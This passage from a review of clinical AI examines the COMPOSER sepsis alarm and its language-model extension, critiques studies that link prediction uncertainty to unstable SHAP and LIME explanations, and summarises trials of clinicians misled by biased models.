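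| Precision (share of alarms that were right) | 23.0% | 24.3% | 13.0% | 13.4% |

The precision figures are hard to reconcile with the other results. If false alarms fell by 85% and the system still caught most sepsis, precision should have risen steeply, yet in intensive care it went from 23.0% to 24.3%. The plain network's numbers cannot all come from the same count. At 23.0% precision, 29.6 false alarms would come with about 9 true ones, but only about 3 in every 100 patient-hours were septic. If the network caught 80% of septic windows, the sensitivity the researchers intended for comparing the models, its precision would have been about 7%, and COMPOSER would have roughly tripled it. If the published 23.0% is right, false alarms must have fallen much less than reported, or true alarms must have fallen by a similar proportion.

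The comparison also doesn't isolate the rejection module. The plain network apparently lacked the layer that scales readings by their age, too. COMPOSER's training settings also list a domain classifier, which researchers usually add to stop a network from relying on differences between hospitals. Any of the three could have reduced false alarms. In intensive care, COMPOSER rejected about a quarter of the non-septic windows, which would have removed about a quarter of the false alarms if they were spread evenly. For rejection to account for the whole 85% reduction, the false alarms would have had to be heavily concentrated in the rejected windows. That is possible, since a good check should reject the windows where the model errs. Running COMPOSER with the rejection module switched off would test this directly, but the main paper doesn't report such a test.

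Shashikumar and colleagues write that it is also not obvious how staff should treat a patient with an "indeterminate" result differently from one with a low score. They suggest sorting these cases by risk score and by how much data is missing, so that the system could recommend, for example, another blood test.

### Deaths before and after the alarm

COMPOSER went live in two San Diego emergency departments on 7 December 2022. When a nurse opened the chart of a patient whose score was above the threshold, an alert appeared with the main factors behind the score. An indeterminate result for an hour set off no alert, so it presumably looked the same to the nurse as a low-risk result. Nurses answered more than half of the alerts by choosing "Will notify MD immediately", and patients whose nurses chose this received antibiotics sooner.

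Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, compared 5,065 septic patients from the 23 months before the launch with 1,152 from the five months after it. After the launch, 9.5% died in hospital. A statistical model of the earlier trend, adjusted for season, severity of illness and other factors, predicted 11.4%. The difference is 1.9 percentage points (95% interval 0.3 to 3.5), a relative fall of 17%, or about 22 lives. In the same period, 53.4% of patients received the full set of recommended sepsis treatments, against a predicted 48.4%.

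More than half of the fall in deaths depends on the prediction. Actual mortality before the launch was 10.3%, so it fell by 0.8 points. The other 1.1 points are a rise that the statistical model predicted but that did not occur. The prediction is reasonable, because the later period fell largely in winter, when sepsis outcomes tend to be worse. But every emergency department in the study had the alarm during those months, so there was no comparison group to confirm it. The hospitals had also trained their nurses and given them regular feedback, which might have improved care by itself. The fall was statistically significant at only one of the two hospitals.

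Boussina and colleagues acknowledge that a study without randomisation cannot establish that the alarm caused the fall. They also did not measure harm to patients without sepsis, such as unnecessary antibiotics. The departments introduced the alert, the rejection module and the list of reasons together, so even a real benefit could not be attributed to any one of them.

### Sending uncertain scores to a language model

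A newer version, COMPOSER-LLM, adds a second kind of flag. In *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system*, Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025) had noticed that scores just above the alarm threshold often led to false alarms. A score above 0.75 still sets off the alarm directly, but a score between 0.5 and 0.75 now goes to Mixtral 8x7B, an open language model that reads the patient's notes. This flag marks a borderline score, whereas the conformal check marks an unfamiliar patient, and a patient can easily trigger one without the other.

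The system prompts Mixtral about one sign at a time, such as fever or low blood pressure, and Mixtral returns yes or no with a short justification. The system runs each question three times and takes the majority answer. A calculator, rather than Mixtral, then uses the signs to rank sepsis against 18 conditions that can resemble or accompany it, from influenza to heart attack. The alarm goes off if sepsis is among the top five and Mixtral has also flagged a suspected bacterial infection.

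On emergency patients from late 2023, precision rose from 22.6% to 52.9%, while sensitivity hardly changed, from 72.9% to 72.1%. In a later trial on live data, with the alerts hidden from staff, precision rose from 25.1% to 58.2%. Two physicians on the research team reviewed 50 of the false alarms and agreed that 31 of the patients had shown signs of a possible bacterial infection, so many of those alarms might still have been useful.

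The scoring rule probably inflates the gain. An alarm for a septic patient counted as true if sepsis was anywhere in the top five, but an alarm for a non-septic patient counted as false only if sepsis ranked first. A non-septic patient with sepsis in third place could set off an alarm that didn't count against the system. A variant that computed only the likelihood of sepsis, with no ranked list, reached a precision of 31.9% at the same sensitivity. That is still better than 22.6%, and it is a safer estimate of how much reading the notes adds.

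These percentages also can't be compared with those from 2021, because the 2021 figures are based on hourly windows and the 2025 figures on whole visits. The unit counted can greatly change the result. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) found that a widely used alarm from the records company Epic had a precision of 14.5% counted by patient and 4% counted by prediction.

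Staff began seeing COMPOSER-LLM's alerts in August 2024. According to *Integrating a Large Language Model Into Sepsis Predictive Tool Improves Clinical Acceptance* (2026), the share of alerts clinicians dismissed with "No infection suspected" fell from 25–30% to 18–22%. This was another before-and-after comparison. Clinicians may have dismissed fewer alerts because more of them were right, so the fall is not evidence that the reasons were accurate.

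### Did anyone check the reasons?

COMPOSER's list of reasons is a feature attribution, which the developers compute by tracing the risk score back through the network to the input variables. In 2021 Shashikumar and colleagues found that temperature, white blood cell count and heart rate were among the variables that contributed most in the hours before sepsis. Doctors associate all three with sepsis, so the lists are plausible, but the researchers did not report testing whether the lists are faithful. Boussina and colleagues showed nurses the lists and did not report how accurate the lists were either.

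None of these studies compared the accuracy of the lists in accepted and rejected cases, though the comparison looks feasible. COMPOSER withholds its prediction for a rejected patient, but researchers could still run the third module on that patient's data to compute the list. They could then replace the listed variables with average values and measure how far the score falls in both groups. Yang and colleagues were closer to such a test because their system can show a list of risk factors beside every prediction, including the flagged ones. They suggest that clinicians use the list to double-check the model's reasoning, but they did not test whether the lists for flagged patients were as accurate as the others.

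The evidence on the language model's reasons is slightly better. CIDRAP's *Study highlights potential use of artificial intelligence to aid in sepsis diagnosis* describes another team's language model that extracted signs of sepsis from the notes of more than 93,000 patients as accurately as physicians. For COMPOSER-LLM, two of the researchers checked Mixtral's outputs against the charts of 50 patients. *Supplementary Material for COMPOSER-LLM* reports that they saw no "significant hallucinations", but gives no error rate and does not separate patients by risk score.

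In at least one published example, a model's explanation contradicts its own earlier answers. Shashikumar and Nemati, in *A Prospective Comparison of Large Language Models for Early Prediction of Sepsis*, print the answers that Mixtral and a smaller model, Llama-3 8B, gave about the same patient. Mixtral answered no to low blood pressure and no to a fast heartbeat, citing normal readings for both. It then answered yes to organ dysfunction and listed low blood pressure and a fast heartbeat among its reasons. Llama-3 answered no to organ dysfunction, though it had cited worsening kidney function as a reason to suspect infection. Mixtral's yes may well have been correct, since the patient had kidney disease. As a safeguard, the system asks three times and takes a vote, but this would not catch a mistake like Mixtral's because the vote covers only the yes or no, and the justification can be wrong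 all three times.

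## Feature attributions: when an uncertain prediction has an unreliable explanation

The comparison missing for COMPOSER, between explanations of uncertain predictions and explanations of the rest, has been made on lower-stakes data, such as measurements of wine, beans and rice. One study from March 2026 disturbed the input to a fixed model and found that the ranking of the variables changed most where the model was uncertain. Another from the same month compared different models on the same input and found that models that agreed on a label often ranked the variables behind it very differently.

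### How SHAP and LIME assign responsibility

SHAP is the best-known method of feature attribution. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, adapted it from a rule in game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. In SHAP, the players are the input variables, and the winnings are the difference between the prediction for this case and the average prediction.

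Suppose a model predicts the 93-year-old intensive-care patient's risk of death from only her age and her creatinine. The average predicted risk is 0.10 and hers is 0.40, so SHAP divides the difference of 0.30 between the two variables. To do this, it uses what the model would predict from each variable alone, say 0.20 from her age and 0.14 from her creatinine. SHAP adds the variables in each possible order, records how far each one moves the prediction, and averages the results for each variable.

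| Order | Age adds | Creatinine adds |
|---|---|---|
| Age first | 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.10 | 0.40 − 0.20 = 0.20 |
| Creatinine first | 0.40 − 0.14 = 0.26 | 0.14 − 0.10 = 0.04 |
| Average (SHAP value) | 0.18 | 0.12 |

The two values add up to 0.30, as they should. On their own, the variables would add only 0.10 and 0.04. The other 0.16 comes from an interaction, because high creatinine raises this model's predicted risk more in old patients. SHAP splits that 0.16 equally between the two variables.

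With *d* variables, the SHAP value of variable *i* is the same average over all *d*! orders:

φᵢ = average of [v(B + i) − v(B)],

where B is the set of variables that come before *i* in a given order and v is the prediction when the model has only those variables. Ten variables already have more than 3.6 million orders. For models built from decision trees, a version called TreeSHAP uses the structure of the trees to get the exact answer quickly. For other models, KernelSHAP estimates it from a sample of combinations.

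Lundberg and Lee proved that, once v is fixed, only this division meets three reasonable conditions, one of which is that the shares add up to the prediction. But *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that the proof leaves the choice of v open, and a model that needs two numbers can't run on one. The common solution is to fill in the missing creatinine with values from patients of all ages. According to *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022), Lundberg and Lee originally used the average prediction given the known variables, which here means filling in creatinine values typical of 93-year-olds. If old patients tend to have high creatinine, the single-variable predictions might then be 0.28 and 0.16 instead of 0.20 and 0.14. The SHAP values would change to 0.21 and 0.09, though both sets are correct for the same model and the same woman.

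*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro and Singh, 2016) introduced LIME, which creates thousands of slightly altered copies of the patient's record and collects the model's prediction for each. It then fits a linear formula to the results, giving more weight to the copies most like the original, and uses the formula's coefficients as the attributions. If the model treats all creatinine levels above 3 alike and the patient's is 5, LIME may attribute almost nothing to creatinine, because small changes to it don't affect the prediction. SHAP may attribute a large share to it, because 5 is far above average. LIME's attributions also depend on which copies it draws, so two runs for the same patient can differ. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identifies this sampling as a source of uncertainty in the explanation, separate from uncertainty in the model.

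Some instability in explanations correctly reflects the model. Günther, Szabados and colleagues note in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) that SHAP values can be stable only where the model is. If a small rise in creatinine lifts the woman's risk from 0.40 to 0.60, her SHAP values have to rise by 0.20 in total. The order of the reasons can change even when the prediction doesn't. In *Boundary-Aware Uncertainty for Feature Attribution Explainers* (2022), Hill, Masoomi and colleagues imagine two patients with similar cholesterol and sodium intake who receive the same diagnosis from a model with a jagged boundary between "ill" and "healthy". The nearest stretch of boundary runs in a different direction for each patient, so each has a different top factor.

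### Adding noise to wine, beans and rice

Mikriukov, Montavon and Höhne (2026), in *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, wanted a way to decide, with little computation, which explanations are worth producing. They ran LIME with 5,000 model queries per explanation, while their uncertainty estimate for a neural network needs 50. If uncertainty predicted bad explanations, a system could decide to withhold an explanation, or to use a more thorough method, before computing it.

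Mikriukov and colleagues used four public datasets, none of them clinical: wines rated good or poor, seven kinds of dry bean, two varieties of rice, and 336 *E. coli* proteins. On each they trained a logistic regression, a random forest, a small neural network and two gradient-boosting models, which add decision trees one at a time to correct the errors of earlier trees. They estimated epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a model's limited knowledge, by measuring how much a prediction varied across 20 refits of the logistic regression, the forest's 100 trees, or 50 runs of the network with random units switched off. The boosting models have no estimate that takes as little computation, so they used a separate random forest to estimate uncertainty for those models. They warn that this substitute may be unreliable wherever the forest's decision boundaries differ from the boosting model's.

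In the first experiment, the researchers disturbed up to 100 test cases by adding noise, deleting values or shuffling values between cases, in seven steps from slight to severe. They averaged the uncertainty and the stability of the explanations over all the cases at each step, then correlated the two averages across the steps. Most combinations of data, model and explanation method gave a correlation below −0.6, which they count as strong. The shuffled data and the small protein table gave weaker results. They also trained a neural network to sort photographs of tomato leaves into healthy and diseased, and the correlation was −1.0 for both explanation methods they tried.

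These correlations are weaker evidence than they appear, because each rests on at most seven points, and the one for one kind of deliberate attack on the neural network rests on three. More noise makes predictions less certain and explanations less stable, so both averages change with the noise level. The noise level itself, which contains no information about any particular leaf, would also have correlated with stability at −1.0.

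Oversight staff need to know whether the more uncertain cases in front of them have less reliable explanations, and the second experiment is much better evidence on this. For wine, beans and rice, Mikriukov and colleagues sorted the undisturbed test cases into thirds by the random forest's uncertainty and picked 50 from each third. They added a little noise to each case ten times and recomputed the SHAP values. In all three data sets and at all three noise levels, the feature rankings changed most in the most uncertain third. The other two thirds differed much less from each other.

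The third experiment tested uncertainty as a filter. The researchers measured stability with Kendall's τ, which takes every pair of variables and compares their order before and after the disturbance:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in reversed order) / all pairs.

An explanation counted as stable if τ was at least 0.7. The rice data have seven variables and therefore 21 pairs, of which no more than three could switch. Taking 500 cases at ten noise levels gave 5,000 explanations per data set. The published precision and recall imply these shares of stable explanations:

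| | All explanations | Most uncertain 10% | Remaining 90% | Most uncertain 50% | Remaining 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine | 65% | 62% | 65% | 55% | 74% |
| Beans | 81% | 11% | 89% | 63% | 99.6% |
| Rice | 88% | 33% | 94% | 75% | 100% |

Flagging the most uncertain tenth of predictions would have worked very well for beans, where nearly nine in ten of the flagged explanations were unstable, but it would have been almost useless for wine. When half of the explanations were withheld, nearly all the remaining ones for beans and rice were stable, but so were most of those withheld. The study's design also helped the filter somewhat, because the researchers measured uncertainty after adding the noise. The filter therefore partly separated lightly disturbed copies of a case from heavily disturbed ones.

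Mikriukov and colleagues attribute the poor result for wine to the data. Wine ratings are subjective, and the forest was uncertain about nearly all of them, so its uncertainty barely distinguished one case from another. The standard deviation of the uncertainty was only half its mean for wine, but about one and a half times its mean for beans and rice. A hospital could calculate this ratio before relying on uncertainty to flag unreliable explanations. The ratio might well be closer to that for wine than to that for beans, since patients with similar records often have different outcomes. With LIME explanations of the neural network's wine predictions, withholding the most uncertain half even lowered the average τ slightly, from 0.75 to 0.73.

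It is also doubtful that the forest's uncertainty was mainly epistemic. If every tree votes yes or no and a share *p* of them vote yes, the variance of the votes is *p*(1 − *p*). This depends only on *p*, so it is highest when the vote is evenly split, whether the split comes from sparse data or from noise. The trees in this study were up to 15 levels deep, and trees that deep tend to give answers close to yes or no. The forest's ordinary probability might therefore have predicted unstable explanations about as well as the variance did.

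Adejumobi and Adeniya (2026), in *Decision-Calibrated Explainable AI for Reliability-Aware Clinical Predictions*, tested the reverse inference, from stable explanations to reliable predictions. They predicted hospital deaths from MIMIC-IV, a newer version of the intensive-care records that Nicora and colleagues used, and perturbed the data of 1,000 patients. For logistic regression, more stable results were more often right. XGBoost, a boosting model, could be stable and wrong. For a neural network, errors did not consistently come with unstable attributions. So even on similar patients and the same task, the link between stability and accuracy depended on the type of model, and a threshold that a hospital tuned for one model might fail if it switched to another.

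### Were the unstable explanations also unfaithful?

Mikriukov and colleagues also conclude that uncertain predictions have less faithful explanations. They took the 50 cases with the lowest uncertainty, the 50 with the highest and 50 chosen at random, and replaced the one to five variables that SHAP ranked highest with their median values from the training data. If SHAP has found the variables that matter, replacing them should change the prediction greatly. The predictions changed far more in the low-uncertainty cases.

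But replacing the top variables can change a confident prediction more than an uncertain one. The test used the squared change in log-odds, the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*). Suppose the replacement lowers one case's predicted probability from 0.98 to 0.50 and another's from 0.55 to 0.50. The log-odds fall by 3.9 and 0.2, so the squared changes are about 15 and 0.04. The first case scores nearly 400 times as high, even if SHAP named exactly the right variables in both. The low-uncertainty cases were probably also the more confident ones, so the test may have measured little more than confidence. A fairer test would compare, within each case, the effect of replacing the top variables with the effect of replacing the same number of randomly chosen ones. If SHAP's choices had a much larger effect than random ones in low-uncertainty cases, but only a slightly larger effect in high-uncertainty cases,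 that would be evidence that the explanations of uncertain predictions are less faithful.

The forests raise a further difficulty, because TreeSHAP calculates exact SHAP values for uncertain predictions as well as for certain ones. The exact values can be less faithful in uncertain cases only if a list of single-variable shares describes the model's behaviour badly there, for example because interactions are strong. That could happen, and Günther and colleagues show what it might look like in a model of heart disease. Raising one man's age in the model lowers his predicted risk, because the shares of the other variables change along with the share for age. But among similar patients the SHAP value for age rises with age, so a doctor would naturally assume that his predicted risk would be higher if he were older. The removal test was not designed to detect this mismatch.

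In a second test, Mikriukov and colleagues added columns of pure noise to the data, retrained the models, and measured how much of the total attribution went to the original variables. The noise columns received a larger share when a prediction was uncertain, which they take as another sign of poor explanations. But a model trained on noise columns may really use them, and then an explanation that includes them is faithful. The same would be true of an explanation showing that the imaginary tumour model relied on a mark in the corner of the image. The result would then still be useful to an overseer, perhaps more so, because it suggests that uncertain predictions more often rest on irrelevant variables and that SHAP can reveal this.

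### Withholding explanations from uncertain predictions

Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition*, had already proposed that a system should withhold an explanation when epistemic uncertainty is high. They argue that an explanation describes the model, and that there is little worth describing where the model has seen little data. Staff would instead see the message "This prediction has been made because the model lacks training". Otherwise, the type of explanation would depend on aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise. The system would show a feature attribution when this uncertainty is low and a counterfactual, a similar case with a different outcome, when it is high.

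The evidence for withholding attributions is a single case. From a data set of 214 glass samples, Zhu and colleagues took the test sample with the highest epistemic uncertainty and plotted its two most important variables, barium content and refractive index. The sample lay far from all the training data. They also plotted how many explanations the system would withhold at each threshold, but this plot can't show whether the withheld explanations were worse than the others.

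The researchers tested aleatoric uncertainty more widely, on ten data sets, four of them medical (breast cancer, heart disease, liver disorders and Parkinson's disease). Each prediction came from the seven most similar training cases. They altered each test case slightly and measured how much its SHAP values changed relative to the size of the alteration. Higher aleatoric uncertainty mostly went with less stable values. With one way of estimating uncertainty, the correlation between aleatoric uncertainty and instability for heart disease rose from 0.21 to 0.48 after they excluded the 30% of cases with the highest epistemic uncertainty. For breast cancer it rose from 0.13 to 0.43. With another estimate, the same step lowered the breast cancer correlation from 0.36 to 0.07. Unstable attributions can therefore accompany either kind of uncertainty, and a rule that withholds explanations only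 when epistemic uncertainty is high would let many unstable ones through.

The best argument for withholding explanations comes from unfamiliar cases in which the prediction is right. Li, Qiao and colleagues (2023), in *Are Data-driven Explanations Robust against Out-of-distribution Data?*, trained image classifiers on photographs from wildlife cameras and tested them on photographs from a location not in the training data. With ordinary training, a fidelity score for the explanations fell from 0.78 to 0.58. In some photographs the classifier named the right animal, but the explanation highlighted tree branches as well. A flag for wrong predictions would miss such a case, whereas a density check might detect the new location. But the classifier may have used the branches. If so, the explanation correctly showed a flaw in the classifier, and withholding it would have hidden that flaw.

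The same objection applies to the example of the imaginary model that mistook a cyst for a tumour. If the scan were unlike the training data, the system would withhold the explanation that could help the radiologist see the mistake. If an explanation is merely unstable, it might be better to show it with a warning that the order of the reasons could easily change. Mikriukov and colleagues similarly suggest displaying the uncertainty beside each explanation in systems that must explain every prediction.

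### Uncertain predictions with plausible explanations

On text, uncertainty sometimes accompanied better explanations, at least by one measure. In *Investigating the Impact of Model Instability on Explanations and Uncertainty*, Marjanović, Augenstein and Lioma (2024) fine-tuned five small language models, including BERT and GPT-2, to judge whether film reviews and tweets were positive or negative and to detect hate speech. Human annotators had marked the words that mattered in each text. The researchers used four methods to score how strongly each word influenced the model, and called an explanation plausible if the highest-scoring words were the ones the annotators had marked. They also damaged the texts in seven ways, from misspellings to masked words.

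These are the correlations between epistemic uncertainty and plausibility before any damage, across all the models and scoring methods:

| Texts | Annotated test texts | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 62 | −0.37 to 0.04 |
| Tweets | 1,659 | 0.18 to 0.25 |
| Hate speech | 1,142 | 0.21 to 0.57 |

Only the 62 film reviews show the expected pattern. In the other two data sets, the less certain a model was, the better its top words tended to match those the annotators had marked. Damaging the texts weakened most of these positive correlations but did not reverse them. Marjanović and colleagues suggest that the models had learned to handle noisy text because the training posts were full of slang and odd spellings. The plausibility measure may also contribute, because it tends to be higher when annotators have marked a larger share of the words, even if the model's scores are random.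 Texts with many marked words could therefore produce a positive correlation if the models were also less certain about them.

The study calculated these correlations only for texts that the models classified correctly. This makes it unusually relevant, because classification errors can't explain any link it finds. A flag might still have identified poor explanations of correct predictions, but for tweets and hate speech it would have picked out the more plausible explanations. Those explanations were not necessarily more accurate, however, because plausibility is different from faithfulness.

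### The same label for different reasons

The second study from March 2026 compared different models' explanations without changing the inputs. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) trained five models on each of 24 data sets, covering subjects from diabetes to spam. Four of the models are built from trees (XGBoost, LightGBM, CatBoost and a random forest), and the fifth, a logistic regression, is linear. The study kept the test cases to which all five models gave the same label, about 68% of the total, and computed SHAP values for every model. Comparing the models two at a time gives ten pairs per case, or 93,510 in all.

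For each pair, Thackshanaramana calculated Spearman's rank correlation between the two sets of SHAP values:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of variables and d is the difference between a variable's two ranks. Identical rankings give 1 and opposite rankings give −1. In 35.4% of the pairs the correlation was below 0.5, the study's threshold for substantial disagreement, and in 18% it was below 0.3. Two tree models had an average correlation of 0.68, while a tree model and the logistic regression had 0.42. In 77% of the pairs, at least one of the top three variables was different.

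The differences can matter to the people concerned. For 200 people in census data whose income XGBoost and logistic regression classified identically, XGBoost's main reasons were marital status, relationship and occupation, while the logistic regression's were education, sex and age. An auditor looking for sex discrimination would flag the logistic regression but not XGBoost.

None of this shows that any explanation was unfaithful. Suppose one model predicts a high risk of death for anyone over 80, and another for anyone with creatinine above 3. Both give the 93-year-old the same label. The first model's explanation is her age, the second's is her creatinine, and both are true. Two models that gave the same output for every possible input would have the same SHAP values, provided the method filled in missing variables in the same way. When exact SHAP values differ, the models must therefore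 differ on some inputs, if only on combinations of values that no patient has. This gives attributions an advantage over density and local fit, which could not distinguish between a tumour model that uses the mass and one that uses the scanner's mark. SHAP evaluates the models on combinations such as a mass without a mark, where their outputs differ.

The study also defined "same prediction" loosely, requiring only the same label, while SHAP explains the underlying score. One model might give a defendant a 0.51 chance of reoffending and another 0.97. Both would label the defendant high-risk, but SHAP would divide very different totals among the features.

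Thackshanaramana argues that the type of model is the main cause of the disagreement, and supports this with a theorem. A linear model gives each variable the same effect whatever the values of the others, so unlike a tree model, it cannot represent the interaction that accounted for 0.16 of the 93-year-old's risk. If the real relationship contains interactions, collecting more data will not make the two kinds of explanation agree. This argument is plausible, but the experiments support it less firmly than Thackshanaramana claims.

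The tree models' explanations came from TreeSHAP and the logistic regression's from KernelSHAP. These methods can fill in missing variables differently, so some of the disagreement may come from them and not from the models. Thackshanaramana repeated the comparison on five data sets with LIME, which treats all models alike, and the gap between tree–tree and tree–linear agreement shrank from 0.26 to 0.08. Thackshanaramana attributes this to LIME's linear formulas, which would make any two models look more alike. That could be the reason, but the gap would also shrink if mixing SHAP methods had created much of it.

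The control experiment has a more serious weakness. To measure how much explanations vary within one type of model, it compared two XGBoost models trained on the same data with different random seeds. Their explanations had an average correlation of 1.000, with a standard deviation of 0.000, compared with 0.37 between XGBoost and logistic regression. The study concludes that chance in training explains none of the difference between the two model types. However, XGBoost's default settings use every row and column of the data for every tree, so the seed has almost no effect, and the control probably compared identical models. Retraining on resampled data, as in the bootstrap, would properly test the effect of chance in training.

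Other figures in the study suggest that the real variation within a type is considerable. Different tree models were far from identical, and neural networks differed from one another nearly as much as from other types of model:

| Pairs compared | Average correlation | Share below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear with linear | 0.83 | 6.7% |
| Tree with tree | 0.72 | 10.0% |
| Neural with neural | 0.55 | 34.4% |
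| Linear with tree | 0.53 | 40.1% |
| Neural with tree | 0.51 | 48.8% |
| Linear with neural | 0.51 | 46.9% |

Thackshanaramana acknowledges that the result for neural networks does not fit the theory neatly. The type of model matters, but so do the training run and the particular algorithm.

### R(x), a score for agreement between explanations

Thackshanaramana turns the disagreement into a reliability score, R(x), for the explanation of a single case. The score is the average rank correlation over all pairs of models that give the case the same label. The study recommends reporting the explanation with confidence if R(x) is above 0.7 and treating it as tentative if R(x) is between 0.5 and 0.7. Below 0.5, staff should not treat any one model's explanation as definitive.

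The study illustrates the score with a defendant from COMPAS, a well-known data set on reoffending. It lists five weights for XGBoost and five for logistic regression, but the reported correlation of 0.30 does not seem to match them. The correlation is 0.66 if all six variables are ranked, with zero for a missing weight, and 0.60 if only the four variables on both lists are ranked. By the study's own threshold, these two explanations agree, even though the main reason is prior convictions in one and age in the other. Spearman's correlation treats a swap between first and second place the same as a swap between the last two, but the defendant may care a great deal about which reason comes first.

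Here is a fresh example. Three models all predict that the 93-year-old will die, and SHAP ranks their reasons as follows.

| | Age | Creatinine | Heart rate | Temperature | Sodium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Random forest | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Logistic regression | 2 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 5 |

XGBoost and the forest differ by one rank on age and one on creatinine, so Σd² = 2 and ρ = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. For XGBoost and the logistic regression, Σd² = 14 and ρ = 0.3, and for the forest and the logistic regression, Σd² = 18 and ρ = 0.1. R(x) is the average of the three ρ values, about 0.43, so staff should not rely on any of the explanations.

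If the hospital had trained only the two tree models, R(x) would have been 0.9, and staff would have reported XGBoost's explanation with confidence, even though XGBoost and its explanation would have been the same. The study's average R(x) also depends on the choice of models. It is 0.57, in the tentative range, for the four tree models and one logistic regression, but would be 0.68 for the four tree models alone. The score therefore depends on which models a hospital includes, and a hospital with only one model can't calculate it.

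To validate the score, Thackshanaramana calculated R(x) from four of the models and checked whether the fifth model's explanation agreed with theirs. It agreed in 89.2% of cases with R(x) above 0.7 and in 34.1% of cases with R(x) below 0.5. This large difference shows that the score does predict whether one more model would give similar reasons. But the study set the thresholds on the same data, and a hospital's own patients might give different results. The test also didn't check what the models had actually used. If all five tumour models had learned to rely on the scanner's mark, SHAP could correctly identify the mark every time and R(x) would be high. R(x) would be just as high if an explanation method made the same mistake about all five models.

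R(x) may still add something to an ordinary reliability estimate. All five models agreed on the label in every case studied, so a flag based on label disagreement would have missed the cases whose explanations conflicted. Thackshanaramana suggests that these conflicts are concentrated near the models' decision boundaries. If so, a flag for borderline scores would catch many of them, and R(x) would be less necessary. Comparing R(x) in borderline and clear-cut cases would test this, and requires only the five models' scores and SHAP values.

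## Clinicians who are shown explanations, warnings and a faulty model

A reliability score or an explanation helps patients only if it changes what staff do, and automation bias makes that less likely. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists suggested ratings for 50 mammograms and let them believe the ratings came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong rather than correct, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

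Two obvious remedies are to show readers the system's reasons, so that they can spot bad ones, and to warn them about doubtful cases.

### A pneumonia model that relied on bones

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested the first remedy in a randomised trial published in *JAMA* in 2023. They showed 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants vignettes (short case descriptions) of real patients with acute respiratory failure, including each patient's history, laboratory results and chest X-ray. Participants judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) had caused the respiratory failure. They assessed two patients without help and then six with a model's predictions, three from a standard model and three from a deliberately biased one. Half of the participants also saw explanations, which were heat maps laid over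 the X-rays.

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one of the biased models, which predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over. The researchers had trained it to predict age and presented its output as a prediction of pneumonia. Its heat maps highlighted signs of age outside the lungs, such as low bone density. The explanation was therefore faithful but the prediction was often wrong, as in the example of the cyst that a model misclassified as a tumour. If explanations let clinicians detect a faulty model, they should have done so here.

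Participants got 73.0% of the diagnoses right without a model. The table shows how much the models changed their accuracy, in percentage points, with 95% intervals.

| | Prediction only | Prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

The heat maps recovered about 2.3 of the 11.3 points that clinicians lost with the biased model, but this difference was not statistically significant (interval −2.7 to 7.2). The trial therefore can't exclude a small harm, or a benefit of up to about two thirds of the loss. It does show that clinicians who saw the heat maps still did much worse than clinicians with no model.

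This may be partly because participants weren't looking for this kind of fault. Healthcare Dive reported that nearly 67% did not know a model could be systematically biased. Heat maps also communicate the problem poorly. They show which pixels affected the output but not how, so a doctor who sees highlighted ribs has to work out for herself that the model was estimating age.

### Bad explanations that changed nothing

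In the Michigan trial, the biased model produced both bad predictions and odd heat maps. In *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020) varied the heat maps separately from the predictions. They asked 1,058 online participants to guess people's ages from photographs, usually with help from a fairly accurate model. Some participants also saw a heat map. It came from the same model, from a second model trained on photographs whose background brightness correlated with the person's age, or from a random process that ignored the photograph and highlighted the background.

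| Shown to participants | Average error in years | Rating of the explanations (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph only | 10.0 | – |
| Prediction | 8.4 | – |
| Prediction and genuine heat map | 8.0 | 5.37 |
| Prediction and second model's heat map | 8.5 | 5.05 |
| Prediction and random heat map | 8.7 | 4.71 |

The model's predictions helped participants, but the differences between the heat maps were not significant. The faulty maps also did not significantly reduce trust, which Chu and colleagues measured by how close a participant's guess was to the model's. A moderate effect is still possible, because the interval for the random maps includes a shift of up to 1.48 years further from the model's guess.

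Ignoring a bad heat map was harmless in this experiment because the prediction beside it always came from the good model. One participant noticed that the model seemed poor at finding faces but accepted its predictions because the ages sounded right. That was sensible here, but it would be a mistake with the tumour model that relies on the scanner's mark, because that model's predictions would also sound right until the hospital replaced the scanner.

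Experts seem to gain little more from explanations than these participants did. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) asked nine sonographers and an obstetric registrar to estimate fetal age from ultrasound images, first alone, then with a model's predictions, and then with explanations that matched parts of each image to parts of training images. Their average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 with the predictions and to 14.3 with the explanations, but only the first fall was significant. The model's own average error was 9.4 days. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, reports the same pattern for 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with predictions and to 88.5% when heat maps were added.

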